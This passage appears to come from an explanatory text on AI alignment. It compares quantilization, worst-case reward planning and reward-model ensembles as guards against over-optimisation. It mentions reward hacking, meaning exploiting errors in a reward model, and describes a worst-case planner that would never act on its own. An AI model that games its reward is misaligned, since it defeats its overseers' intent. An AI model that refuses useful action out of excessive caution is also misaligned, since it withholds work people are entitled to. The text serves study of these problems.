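Choosing from the top 10% makes any plan at most ten times as likely as before, whatever errors the score contains and even if nobody knows where they are. But the system gives up almost half of the available score. It also has to start from plans that are reasonably safe, and the risk accumulates. If each decision carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, a hundred independent decisions carry a 63% chance of at least one. If the starting plans are human ones, the system can't choose a plan that no human would have considered, which removes much of the reason for building a superintelligence.

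A third approach is to plan for the worst reward function the evidence allows. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several versions, including maximising the worst-case reward of each state or of a whole route. In the off-switch example, the worst case is −20. A machine that considered only the worst case would never act on its own, even if it were 99% sure and acting was worth 9.7 on average. In Lavaland, the same caution would keep the robot off harmless terrain that its designer forgot to mention.

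Developers can use a milder version with reward models by training several and giving an answer a low score if the models disagree about it. Sun and van der Schaar describe such ensembles as a practical way to reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Models trained on the same data can share the same errors. If none of the reward functions inferred from the walker's behaviour took the flowers into account, all of them would give a good score to digging up the bed, and the worst-case score would look no different from the best.
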